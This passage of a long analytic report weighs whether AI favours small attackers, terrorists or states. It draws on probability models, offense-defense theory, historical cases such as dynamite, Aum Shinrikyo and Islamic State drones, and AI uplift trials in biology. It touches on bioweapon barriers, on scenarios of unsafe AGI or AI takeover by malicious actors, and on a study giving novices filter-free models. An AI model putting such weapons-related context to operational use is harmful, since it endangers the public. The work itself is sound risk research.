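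Bostrom thinks the only general protection against Type-1 dangers is policing that can stop anyone, anywhere. He illustrates how far this might go with a "freedom tag" that every citizen wears around the neck. An AI system checks recordings from the tag's cameras and microphones for suspicious activity. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks because he considers them well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak. One drawback is that such a system would be a nearly ideal instrument of control for an authoritarian ruler.

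In *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (Nautilus, 2019), the writer Émile P. Torres thought that states might instead become obsolete. "Omniviolence" is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for a condition in which a few people can kill a great many. Torres argued that if anyone can attack anyone anywhere, states can't provide the security that justifies their existence, but conceded that defensive technology might stay ahead. A few successful attacks seem at least as likely to make states stronger, since frightened citizens accept controls they would otherwise reject.

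### Twenty groups or a thousand

Bostrom's prediction about easy nukes depends on numbers. If enough people are able to do something terrible, somebody will. Suppose N groups each have a chance p of succeeding in a given year, and their attempts are independent. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one success each year is 2 per cent with 20 groups, 9.5 per cent with 100 and 63 per cent with 1,000. If 20 groups keep trying for ten years, the chance over that period is 18 per cent. A defence that stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts therefore fails in most years against 1,000 groups. Cheaper AI could raise the risk by increasing N, through the access effect, or by making each group more competent, which would increase p.

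This calculation applies mostly to terrorists and lone killers. It is useful only where a single success is a disaster. A bank can survive a successful thief, so for fraud the important figure is the total loss. The calculation also assumes a fixed yearly chance of attack, which is a poor description of rulers, because there are few of them and whether one starts a war depends on what he expects to gain.

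Even small groups' attempts won't be independent. Groups that take advice from the same downloaded AI model, for example, might all be misled by the same mistake. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that a technical obstacle stops every group, and a 10 per cent chance that each group has a 1 in 100 chance of success. Each group's average chance is still 1 in 1,000, but the chance that any of 1,000 groups causes a disaster is only about 10 per cent, because in most cases they all fail together. If the obstacle can be overcome, though, about ten of the groups will succeed in the same year, so a shared obstacle makes a disaster less likely but more severe if it happens.

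Defenders also learn from failed attempts. Suppose each failure makes the next group's chance of success 1 per cent smaller than the last group's. If the first group's chance is 0.001, the expected number of successes never exceeds 0.001/0.01, or 0.1, however many groups try. The chance of disaster is 9.5 per cent whether a thousand groups try or a million.

| Groups | Independent attempts | Shared obstacle | Defenders learn |
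|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 9.5% |

The 1 per cent figure is invented, and attackers learn too. Bostrom points out that after one successful attack, everyone would know it was possible, which would probably attract imitators. Defenders can learn from a failed attempt only if they find out about it, and a group that fails in private may leave no trace.

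The formula also suggests that halving the number of dangerous groups, from 100 to 50, would nearly halve the yearly chance, from 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. But Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from Type-1 technologies by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows whether a future technology would need one willing destroyer or many thousands, so he spreads the uncertainty roughly evenly over several factors of ten. Halving the residual covers about 0.3 of one factor of ten, which is 10 per cent of a range spanning three factors and 5 per cent of a range spanning six. Breaking up terrorist groups therefore helps a great deal while catastrophic attacks are difficult, but would lose most of its value if they became easy.

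### How many people want this?

Most violent groups don't belong in the calculation. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, argued that few terrorists would cause an existential catastrophe even if they could, because their political aims depend on people surviving. The Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by dismantling global society. Torres makes a similar argument about states. North Korea's leaders may dream of dominating the world, but a nuclear winter that ruined farming would make it harder for them to keep control of large territories. If only 20 of 1,000 violent groups want indiscriminate destruction, the yearly chance in the simple formula falls from 63 per cent to 2 per cent.

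The exceptions are fanatics who think the world must be destroyed to be saved, people who want humans extinct to protect the biosphere or end all suffering, and people who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Torres notes that some of these people would become dangerous only once the means were widely available. Past attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how many there are.

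Participants in an online forum debate, *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, disagreed about whether a small attacker could outweigh strong defenders. The opening post raised the concern that people like mass shooters, who will sacrifice a lot to hurt others, might get hold of an AI capable of taking over the world. It assigned a probability of one half to each of three conditions: that such a person exists, that one of them obtains the AI's code, and that one who has the code takes over before anyone else can. Multiplying these gave a 1 in 8 chance of such a takeover, assuming AI would improve very suddenly.

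A commenter replied that anyone who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible already had more effective options than a mass shooting, and that such people are probably very rare, since we don't see anyone using those options. Another cited a summary of a US Department of Justice study of mass shooters, which found that they typically had a violent and traumatic background, a recent crisis and easy access to guns. Hardly any had an abstract wish to maximise harm. The original poster conceded this about shooters but answered that one person among eight billion might be enough. Individuals have rarely had the chance to cause destruction on a world scale, so the lack of past cases proves little.

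The commenter's argument seems strong for the kinds of terrorists and killers seen so far, but weaker for the rare person who isn't tempted by current tools. The 1 in 8 estimate deserves little weight. The poster gave each condition a probability of one half because it seemed as plausible as not, and such guesses can produce almost any answer. A third participant estimated their own chance of seizing such an AI, through an imagined connection to a famous billionaire, at 1 in 20 million. That figure is for one person rather than everybody, so it doesn't contradict the first, but neither is based on data.

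At least one large group has wanted an apocalypse. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which gained more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training. Its leaders first predicted the end of the world, then tried to cause it without telling most of the members. Their weapons killed far fewer people than they had hoped. Nielsen notes that groups like this have mostly not been very competent, and fears that superintelligent AI would increase "the supply of apocalyptic competence".

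Good motives don't prevent accidents. Torres imagines that 500 people out of ten billion have access to a button that would destroy civilisation, and that each has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 99 per cent. The formula is the same as for many attackers, but it doesn't require anyone to intend harm, so it applies to respectable laboratories as much as to terrorists. Torres concludes that if dangerous technologies become widely accessible, error could be a greater threat than terrorism.

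### When more effort helps the defender

AI will change p, because it makes both attack and defence easier. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude that in many conflicts, increased investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their simplest example is a search for flaws in software. An attacker needs a "zero day", which is a flaw that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose the software contains V flaws, the attacker finds A of them, the defender finds D, and both search at random. The expected number of zero days is

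A × (V − D) / V

Suppose there are ten flaws and both sides spend the same amount looking for them. If each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days, because the two will probably find different flaws. The expected number rises to 1.6 if each finds two and peaks at 2.5 if each finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. The defender eventually wins because the number of flaws is limited and the attacker can't use a flaw that the defender also knows about.

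Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions. When armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its troops at a thinly held part of the border, but once armies are large enough, the defender can hold the whole border in strength. In 1940 Germany invaded France through a stretch of border France had left unfortified, apparently in part because of the cost. Garfinkel and Dafoe think France would probably have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

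The pattern appears when four conditions hold: fully protecting a point defeats any attack there, the defender can eventually protect every point, gaps remain until then, and an attack that fails at every point fails overall. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions. A ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors because they would get in each other's way. If each interceptor has some chance of missing, doubling both the attacking missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that hit the ship, on average.

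The flaw-finding model also shows how a weak attacker can beat a strong defender. Suppose the defender has found nine of the ten flaws, and an attacker with a ninth of the defender's resources finds one. There is a 10 per cent chance that this is the flaw the defender missed. If 20 such attackers search independently, the chance that at least one finds it rises to 88 per cent. A defender much stronger than each attacker can therefore still lose when there are many of them. But if the defender finds the tenth flaw too, the chance is zero, no matter how many attackers there are.

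Programmers keep adding new flaws to real software, so Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win decisively only if defenders can find most of the flaws faster than new ones appear. AI that writes a lot of code could make that harder. Automated tools may also help the defender because two sides with similar tools will tend to find the same flaws. In Lohn's example of what happens when they don't, a superior defensive system fixes a million weaknesses and an inferior attacking system finds only a thousand, but the attacker can still get in if any of the thousand is not among the million.

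If this theory is right, hackers may do best partway through the transition period, after AI has made them much better at finding flaws but before defenders have found nearly all of those flaws. Bruce Schneier also expected quick actors to do well early and strong ones to catch up, but he attributed this to how slowly institutions adopt new tools. The model doesn't show how long the period when attackers do best would last or how much damage they could do during it.

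### Patching software and protecting people

When someone finds a flaw in software, the maker can write one fix and send it to every user. Lohn adds that defenders have good reasons to share what they learn, because a warning from one helps all the others. Attackers who share their techniques risk exposing them. Defenders can also run large AI models on their own machines and watch everything that happens there. An intruder must either use only what will run unnoticed on the victim's computers or send data out and risk discovery.

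Installing a repair usually takes longer than writing it. An update may require a restart, interrupt a service or break something else. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded airlines. Hospitals and water companies can't just shut down to install updates. So AI that writes repairs faster may help less than AI that checks whether they are safe to install. Flaws in hardware may have no easy repair. Lohn thinks that small organisations, which can't afford expert staff, might gain most from AI defenders, and that cybersecurity is too varied for one answer about whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

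Defence against disease is slower at nearly every step. Researchers have to develop and test a vaccine, factories have to make every dose, and health workers have to deliver it. An infection can spread in the meantime, and the deaths it causes can't be undone the way lost data can be restored from a backup. Diseases also spread to the attacker's own side, which deters states and most terrorists but not the "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

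Biology is slow for attackers too. A hacker can try thousands of times in a day, whereas work with living material takes time, equipment and practice, which AI advice alone doesn't supply. Defenders may also not need a separate countermeasure for every possible disease, because clean indoor air and protective equipment work against many infections, including new ones. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, these measures protect many points at once. No one knows whether they could come close to protecting every point, and Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work.

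Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that attackers are likely to gain from AI sooner than defenders, because exploiting an existing weakness usually takes less planning and coordination than building a full defence. But they stress that the same AI system can favour attack in one field and defence in another. Their paper classifies the factors involved but doesn't measure them. Present theory gives more reason for long-run hope about software than about biology, because software comes closer to meeting the conditions under which defence eventually wins.

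Nielsen says the best sceptical reply to fears about biology is that institutions will adapt as they always have. They can control laboratory equipment, screen orders for genetic material and use police and intelligence work, and they will have powerful AI to help them. Scientists can also hold back, and Nielsen cites a group that publicly gave up work towards one kind of synthetic organism after recognising how dangerous it could be. He expects this approach to work well in the short term, but he doubts that institutions can keep up in the medium term, because superintelligent AI could make dangerous discoveries much faster than people ever have. His doubt therefore depends on how fast AI improves, which can't be determined from the theory of attack and defence.

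### If many people could build unsafe AI

AI itself might be the black ball. In *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a short post for the research group AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) considers a future in which a very large number of people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone can build a safe version. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Bergal had noticed that large organisations made most of the frontier progress, but that smaller teams followed close behind with far fewer resources. She asked readers whether to take such scenarios seriously, and left the question open.

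She lists the conditions that would make it likely. Safe AGI would have to be considerably harder to build than unsafe AGI. Progress would have to depend more on software than on compute, or the compute available to individuals would have to grow quickly while unsafe AGI remained a fairly simple extension of existing methods. Organisations would also have to be bad at keeping their software secret, whether through poor security or because somebody was willing to extort it from their researchers.

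The condition about compute looks doubtful, since few organisations can pay to train a leading model. But a small group may still reach the necessary level a few years after the leaders, or immediately if it uses stolen or published weights. Bergal's scenario requires the search for a safe design to take longer than that delay.

The first organisation able to build unsafe AGI will probably be a rich company or a state. If it builds one and causes a catastrophe, a mainstream institution or an authoritarian ruler will have decided the outcome before any small group had the chance. Small groups become decisive only if the leaders recognise the danger and hold back, or if the world could survive one unsafe system but not thousands.

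Bergal also describes a variant in which somebody builds safe AGI first, but it can't protect the world from the unsafe systems that others build soon afterwards. Whether the leaders' larger budgets could save them would depend on what the unsafe systems attacked. A safe AGI might repair nearly every flaw in the world's software before a weaker rival found one, but it could not vaccinate eight billion people overnight.

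## What history shows about who gains first

We need past cases to learn how often small attackers have done well, because theory can only predict when they should. For any technology, we can ask who developed it, who first used it to harm people, how long that user kept an advantage, and who had gained most by the end. The answers differ for dynamite, nuclear weapons, computer worms and small drones, largely because some were much easier for outsiders to get than others.

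The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin bases her book *Power to the People* on the difference between "closed" and "open" technologies. According to *Roundtable XII-14*, a scholarly discussion of the book (Law, Avant and colleagues, 2021), she calls a technology closed if states or scientific elites restrict access to it, as they do with nuclear weapons. She calls it open if private people can buy it and invent new uses for it, as they did with dynamite.

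### Dynamite and the Kalashnikov

Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867 as a safer and more powerful explosive for industry. Armies found it too shattering and unstable for long-range artillery, which revolutionaries didn't need. The Russian group Narodnaya Volya, the Irish-American Clan na Gael and anarchists in many countries worked out how to use dynamite in small bombs before any army did. Nobel tried to control it through patents and his own factories, but imitators soon produced as many as 125 varieties, and governments were reluctant to restrict something that mines and railways depended on.

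According to a review in War on the Rocks, Cronin found that the vast majority of 1,291 reported bombings took place within 150 miles of a high-explosives factory. This suggests that the supply of explosives drove the attacks. But factories also tended to be near cities and railways, where the targets were, so some of the attacks would have been near a factory anyway.

The bombers kept their advantage for about four decades but gained little from it. Narodnaya Volya killed Tsar Alexander II in 1881 with bombs based on nitroglycerine, dynamite's active ingredient. That morning he had approved a plan to give elected representatives a small advisory role in government. His son dropped the plan and strengthened the police. In London, the Irish bombings led the police to create a special branch that long outlived the campaign. Anarchists killed a president of France and a president of the United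 States, but they used a knife and a revolver, not dynamite. Nobel and the people who dug mines and built railways gained the most from dynamite.

The Kalashnikov rifle is a better example of a technology that empowered small groups. The Soviet army adopted it in 1948 and at first didn't share it even with allies. Under Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet Union supplied it to other countries to win friends, and factories in China, Egypt and Poland were soon making copies. Cronin cites figures showing that rebels won 34.9 per cent of their wars against states between 1900 and 1949 and 55 per cent after 1950. She doesn't attribute the increase to the rifle alone, and the collapse of the colonial empires is an obvious alternative explanation. If the rifle did help, the rebels benefited from a weapon that governments had made and given away.

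### Nuclear weapons

The first country to build an atomic bomb was also the first to use one. The United States spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, killing more than 100,000 people. These are still the only nuclear attacks, and an elected government carried them out.

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted four years. On 20 September 1949 the CIA wrote that the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb by the middle of 1953. The Soviets had tested one three weeks earlier. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had saved them a good deal of work. Theft shortened the American lead, but Stalin's government also had the factories, scientists and prisoners it needed to use what it stole.

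Nine states now have nuclear weapons and no terrorist group does, although Osama bin Laden wanted them. The journalist Peter Bergen, writing in CTC Sentinel (2026), describes how bin Laden met a dismissed Pakistani nuclear scientist before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bin Laden claimed, almost certainly falsely, to have fissile material, and the scientist showed him a sketch of a bomb, but nothing came of the meeting.

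### From worms to state hacking

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He apparently meant no damage, but a design mistake made the program copy itself far too often, and it disabled about 6,000 machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Within weeks the American government funded a permanent emergency team for such incidents. In 2000 a Filipino student's ILOVEYOU worm spread around the world in a day. Prosecutors dropped the case because the Philippines had no law against what he had done.

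For about 20 years, one programmer could have this kind of effect with almost no money. Then governments became better at it. Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010 and which most attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges. Russian military intelligence released NotPetya in 2017, and the White House put the damage at $10 billion. The same year, North Korea's WannaCry worm disrupted British hospitals by using a flaw that the US National Security Agency had found and kept to itself until somebody leaked the agency's tool. Criminals have also made steady money from ransomware.

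This is close to the cycle Bruce Schneier described, in which quick outsiders gain first and strong institutions gain more later. But the strong institutions here include the governments of Russia and North Korea. In the roundtable, Deborah Avant similarly objects that Cronin assumes states will usually manage violence for the better, and so overlooks how much new technology helps malevolent governments.

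### Islamic State's drones

*Virtual Plotters. Drones. Weaponized AI?* (Gartenstein-Ross, Shear and Jones, 2019) describes four stages that violent groups go through when they adopt consumer technology. During early adoption, a group tries something new and mostly fails. During iteration, companies improve the technology for their customers, which also helps the group. At breakthrough, the group's success rate rises sharply. During competition, governments and companies develop countermeasures, and the group tries to get around them.

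Small drones fit this account well. *Terrorists and Technological Innovation* (Gartenstein-Ross, Clarke and Shear, 2020) begins with the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to turn a remote-controlled helicopter into a weapon in 1994, but the helicopter crashed. By 2011 an American, Rezwan Ferdaus, was planning to fly explosives into the Pentagon on model aircraft with a commercial autopilot, but the authorities arrested him. Around 2014, cheap quadcopters that almost anyone could fly came on the market, and Islamic State began filming from the air.

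In October 2016 an Islamic State drone killed two Kurdish soldiers who were examining it after it came down. Rassler (2018), in *The Islamic State and Drones*, reports that by the following spring the group was carrying out 60 to more than 100 drone bombings a month. It had bought its equipment from at least 16 companies in at least seven countries and added simple parts of its own. An American general recalled a day when a dozen drones hovered over Iraqi forces and the only available response was small-arms fire, even though coalition aircraft controlled the sky above the drones.

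By September 2017 reported sightings had fallen to seven for the month. The advantage had lasted about a year, and Rassler notes that the drones did not kill many people. It is hard to know how much countermeasures contributed to the decline, because Islamic State was losing its cities and workshops at the same time. Gartenstein-Ross and colleagues thought in 2020 that violent groups still had an advantage over anti-drone systems, though 155 manufacturers were already making such systems. Since then Russia and Ukraine have built small drones in enormous numbers. The Combating Terrorism Center's *On the Horizon* argues that what they have learned will make drones easier for violent groups to use, so the cycle may start again.

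The four stages are meant as a frequent pattern rather than a law, since some groups never reach breakthrough and others succeed at the first attempt. Both detailed case studies, on drones and on social media, cover technologies that violent groups did master. It is also hard to say what would count against the theory, because it treats an early failure as a step in learning. Its most useful idea is that companies do much of the attackers' development work without meaning to. This should matter most when the harmful use is close to the ordinary one, as dropping a grenade from a drone is close to filming with it. It should matter less for nuclear weapons, which companies don't improve for ordinary customers.

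| Technology | Developed by | First used to harm by | How long the advantage lasted | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | An inventor and his companies | Revolutionaries | About four decades | Industry |
| Nuclear weapons | The US government | The US government | Four years | A few states, some of them authoritarian |
| Computer worms | Students and hobbyists | A student, by mistake | About 20 years | States and criminal gangs |
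| Small armed drones | Consumer companies | Islamic State | About a year | Armies |

Authoritarian rulers did well from at least two of these technologies and criminals from one, but terrorists did not gain most from any of them. The table therefore gives little support to the view that terrorists will dominate a period of rapid change, and much more support to fears about authoritarian rulers.

### Aum Shinrikyo

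Aum Shinrikyo's failures are especially informative because the cult had a great deal of money and many highly trained scientists. Shoko Asahara founded it in the mid-1980s as a yoga studio in Tokyo. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) gives estimates of 40,000 to 60,000 members worldwide, most of them in Russia. The Japanese government put the cult's assets at about $1 billion. Members gave it their savings and houses. It also ran noodle restaurants and computer shops, sold Asahara's bathwater at $20 for a small bottle, and collected $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving town.

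Aum modelled itself on the Japanese government, with 24 ministries and departments. Its science ministry reportedly had more than 300 members. Recruits included physicists, doctors and an organic chemist who is said to have joined because the cult's laboratories were better than his university's.

In 1990 Aum spent millions of dollars on a parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. Bleek thinks this humiliation turned the leaders from preparing to survive the apocalypse to trying to start it. Many of their ideas for starting it were bad. Members went to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and the cult bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium for a bomb.

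The biological weapons programme was more serious, but it failed. In 1990 and 1993, members sprayed what they hoped were deadly agents in and around Tokyo. Their targets included the parliament and an airport. No one appears to have fallen ill. One member reportedly slipped into a production tank and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of disease afterwards. Asahara eventually decided that the Americans had exaggerated the threat of biological weapons to trick groups like his into wasting time.

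Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world. Its chemical programme killed people, but on a far smaller scale. The cult used sarin, a nerve agent, to try to kill judges in a case against it, but the wind shifted and eight people in a nearby apartment building died instead, as Fox News reported. On 20 March 1995, members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. The attack killed 13 people and injured 6,252, according to a newspaper column that Wittes (2011) quotes in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*.

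Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, later led a study of what had gone wrong, *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011). He and his colleagues interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. They describe the reasons chemistry went better than biology as complex, but one was tacit knowledge, which is skill that people acquire through practice and can't fully write down. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said at the launch, as quoted in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). He added that a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The head of Aum's biological programme had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* goes further and argues that tacit knowledge is the main obstacle to making such weapons at all, according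 to the summary in *Notes on Barriers to Bioweapons*.

Aum's way of working made the shortage of skill worse. To keep the weapons secret, the leaders did most of the key work themselves and made little use of the many better-qualified people in the cult. A strict hierarchy let them start projects quickly and fund them generously, but it also left people with poor judgement in charge. The leaders isolated or killed members who objected.

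The police could have stopped the cult much earlier. Japan had no law that specifically banned making poison gas. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from a cult building, officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Still, even limited policing had an effect. In 1990, after police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure can badly disrupt a weapons programme without deterring the people who run it.

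How reassuring this is depends on why Aum failed. Bleek thinks any of several obstacles would have been enough to stop the biological programme. A machine that removed one of them might therefore have changed nothing. But he also thinks the cult's bungling mattered as much as the difficulty of the task, and a more competent group might do better. He warns against generalising much from a single case, especially one this strange. Danzig was more worried by the cult's persistence. He compared such groups to people playing Russian roulette, who can keep pulling the trigger until "one of the chambers turns out to be loaded".

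AI might have helped Aum with honest advice as well as technical facts. Frightened followers have good reasons not to tell a guru that his plan is hopeless, but those reasons don't apply to software. Such advice could have saved the cult years of wasted effort if its leaders had listened. Nobody can know whether they would have, and their search for an earthquake machine suggests that a lack of information may not have been their problem.

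Later groups did no better. Islamic State at its height had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's, yet Bergen reports in CTC Sentinel that its chemical weapons remained crude. The anthrax letters of 2001 did kill five people in the United States, but the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a government researcher who already had the skills and had access to secure laboratories. Ivins died before any trial. Bergen points out that Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, killed about ten times as many people with guns in an Orlando nightclub in 2016 as the letters had.

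### Do terrorists get what they want?

A group may kill many people and still achieve nothing by it. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work*, Max Abrahms (2006) compared the stated aims of the 28 groups that the US State Department listed as foreign terrorist organisations in 2001 with what happened. The groups achieved three of their 42 policy aims, or 7 per cent, even counting partial successes. Hezbollah achieved two, by driving first foreign peacekeepers and later Israel out of southern Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka achieved the third. Both groups attacked soldiers more often than civilians. Abrahms argued that people who see civilians attacked conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, whatever the attackers say, and so see no point in making concessions.

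William Rose and Rysia Murphy replied to Abrahms by citing the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, which killed 191 people three days before a Spanish election. The opposition won and withdrew Spain's troops from Iraq. Abrahms answered that Madrid was a rare exception. Jakana Thomas challenged him more broadly in *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014). She found that in African civil wars, governments were more likely to negotiate with and make concessions to rebels who carried out more terrorist attacks.

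These results are compatible because a seat at the negotiating table is much easier to win than a new state or a religious government. But Abrahms's 7 per cent has no obvious standard of comparison, because weak groups with extreme aims would probably fail by peaceful means too. It also leaves out a kind of success that matters here: a group can block other people's goals even if it never achieves its own. Andrew Kydd and Barbara Walter have described how extremists can wreck a peace agreement by making each side distrust the other.

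### Starting a war and steering it

It is hard to measure whether one violent act changes a country's course, because countries where people try to kill the leader are usually in trouble already. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) gets around this by comparing what happened after successful and failed assassination attempts. It covers 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 succeeded. The comparison works because once somebody has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. Hitler, for example, survived a bomb in a Munich beer hall in 1939 because he left early, 13 minutes before it went off.

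Jones and Olken found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after an attempt failed. They found no comparable effect when the leader was a democrat. The effects on war were mixed, with some sign that assassinations made small conflicts worse. So a single attacker can change history, but mostly where one person holds a great deal of power. The result is an average over a few dozen deaths, and some countries moved the other way, as Russia did after 1881. It is even weaker evidence about whether assassins get the change they hoped for.

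These data exclude the killing of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo on 28 June 1914 because he was the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, not the ruler. It is still the best-known example of a small group setting off something enormous. One conspirator threw a bomb at the archduke and missed. Later the archduke's driver took a wrong turn and stopped near another conspirator, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke. Germany promised to support Austria-Hungary on 5 July. Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July and declared war on 28 July. Within another week most of the great powers were fighting.

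Governments decided every step after the shooting, and Princip had no say in what they did. Earlier Balkan crises had passed without a general war, so the shooting may have made the difference, though it may only have changed the date of a war that was coming anyway. Princip wanted the South Slavs to leave Austrian rule and unite, and a Yugoslav kingdom was formed in December 1918. Judged only by that aim, he succeeded, but by then Serbia had lost a large part of its population and he had died in prison.

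The anthrax letters had a similar effect on a smaller scale. They carried the words "Death to America", and Bergen says they helped persuade President George W. Bush that terrorists were now using weapons of mass destruction. This was one of the fears behind the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although some of Bush's officials had wanted to attack the country immediately after 11 September, before anybody had heard of the letters. The invasion and the civil war that followed killed some 200,000 Iraqi civilians and 4,418 American service members. Bergen adds that the war helped create the alliance it was meant to prevent, between Saddam Hussein's former officials and al Qaeda, whose Iraqi branch then built crude chemical bombs.

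### Old warnings

Aum's attack led many people to expect worse. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that senior public figures and political scientists predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. A US commission led by the former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent made the best-known of these predictions in December 2008, saying that unless the world acted decisively, terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013.

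No terrorist group carried out a mass-casualty attack of this sort in those years. But in August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus, over 1,400 by the American government's count. The United States and its allies blamed the Syrian government. The commission was right that such weapons would cause mass deaths again, but an authoritarian ruler seems to have been responsible rather than a terrorist group.

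One failed forecast proves little, because an event with a 51 per cent chance of happening will fail to happen almost half the time, and the commission could say that its warning had worked. The longer record is more informative. A 50 per cent chance over five years is equivalent to about 13 per cent a year. If that had been the true risk, the chance of getting from 2009 to the end of 2025 without such an attack would have been only about 9 per cent, so the commission's estimate was probably too high. But the record can't rule out a risk of 3 per cent a year, which would still be alarming, because 17 years would pass without an attack about 60 per cent of the time at that level.

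The astronomer Martin Rees made a broader prediction in 2002, betting that biological terrorism or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400. COVID-19 killed more than 1.8 million people by the end of 2020, on official counts. Rees was right if the virus escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, and Pinker was right if it spread naturally from animals. The two could not agree on a winner when the term ended, and in September 2026 Bergen still described the origin of the virus as unsettled. Even if Rees did win, the cause would have been an accident at a research institution rather than terrorism.

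Discover's *Islamic State Video Shows Weaponized Drones at War* reports that experts at an October 2015 war game in Washington predicted that groups like Islamic State would attack with small commercial drones and use them to film propaganda. Both predictions came true within about 15 months. The experts were predicting a new use for products already on sale. Those who expected mass-casualty weapons assumed that terrorists would acquire skills that no group had yet shown, and they were wrong, at least on timing.

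### How far the past applies to AI

People choose famous cases like these because something striking happened in them. A longer list would include many technologies that violent groups tried and abandoned, or never tried. Historians also hear more about attacks that worked. The Japanese authorities did not notice Aum's biological attacks of 1990, and a less notorious group might have kept such a failure secret for good. Unrecorded failures make terrorists look more capable than they are, but they also hide how often people have tried.

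Bergen thinks AI could end terrorists' poor record with weapons of mass destruction because, together with synthetic biology, it may lower barriers that have been very high. He also notes that terrorists are often well educated. He and a colleague looked at 79 people behind five major attacks and found that more than half had attended university, many to study science or engineering. Such people might be able to make good use of AI as an expert adviser. But Bergen concedes that terrorists usually prefer methods they know will work, such as guns and vehicles, and AI doesn't make those less attractive.

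He argues partly from the fact that the leaders of AI companies are raising the alarm now, whereas politicians raised the earlier one. This argument is weaker than it looks because company leaders, though they know their products better than politicians do, may also gain from having people believe those products are extraordinarily powerful. Aum failed partly because it lacked people with hands-on experience, and we can't learn from history whether AI can replace them.

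## What experiments show about AI help for novices and experts

Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but the people in charge of its biological weapons had little practical skill with bacteria. Researchers can run an uplift trial to test whether AI makes up for missing skill. They recruit people with little experience of a task, randomly assign them to two groups, give one group AI, and count how many people in each group succeed. Random assignment should make the groups about equally talented and hard-working, so a large difference in success probably comes from the AI.

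The comparison group must have the internet, because any real attacker has it. Suppose 1 person in 100 could do a task with no help, 10 in 100 with the internet, and 12 in 100 with both the internet and AI. Researchers who gave the comparison group no help would report a twelvefold improvement, but the improvement over the internet alone is only 1.2-fold.

Trials that test only novices also can't show whether AI helps the weak more than the strong, because experts may gain too. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5 to 10 per cent and experts' from 60 to 80 per cent. The novices' rate doubles and the experts' rises by only a third, yet the experts' lead grows from 55 percentage points to 70. The novices' own rate is what matters if one success would be a catastrophe, but the comparison matters more when two sides are competing, as hackers and security teams are.

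### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices work in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Together, their tasks resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was a harmless one that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The novices had to work out the methods themselves and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

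The researchers gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. Everyone got four hours of training in using AI before the random draw. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them, and the researchers had publicly registered their main measure of success in advance.

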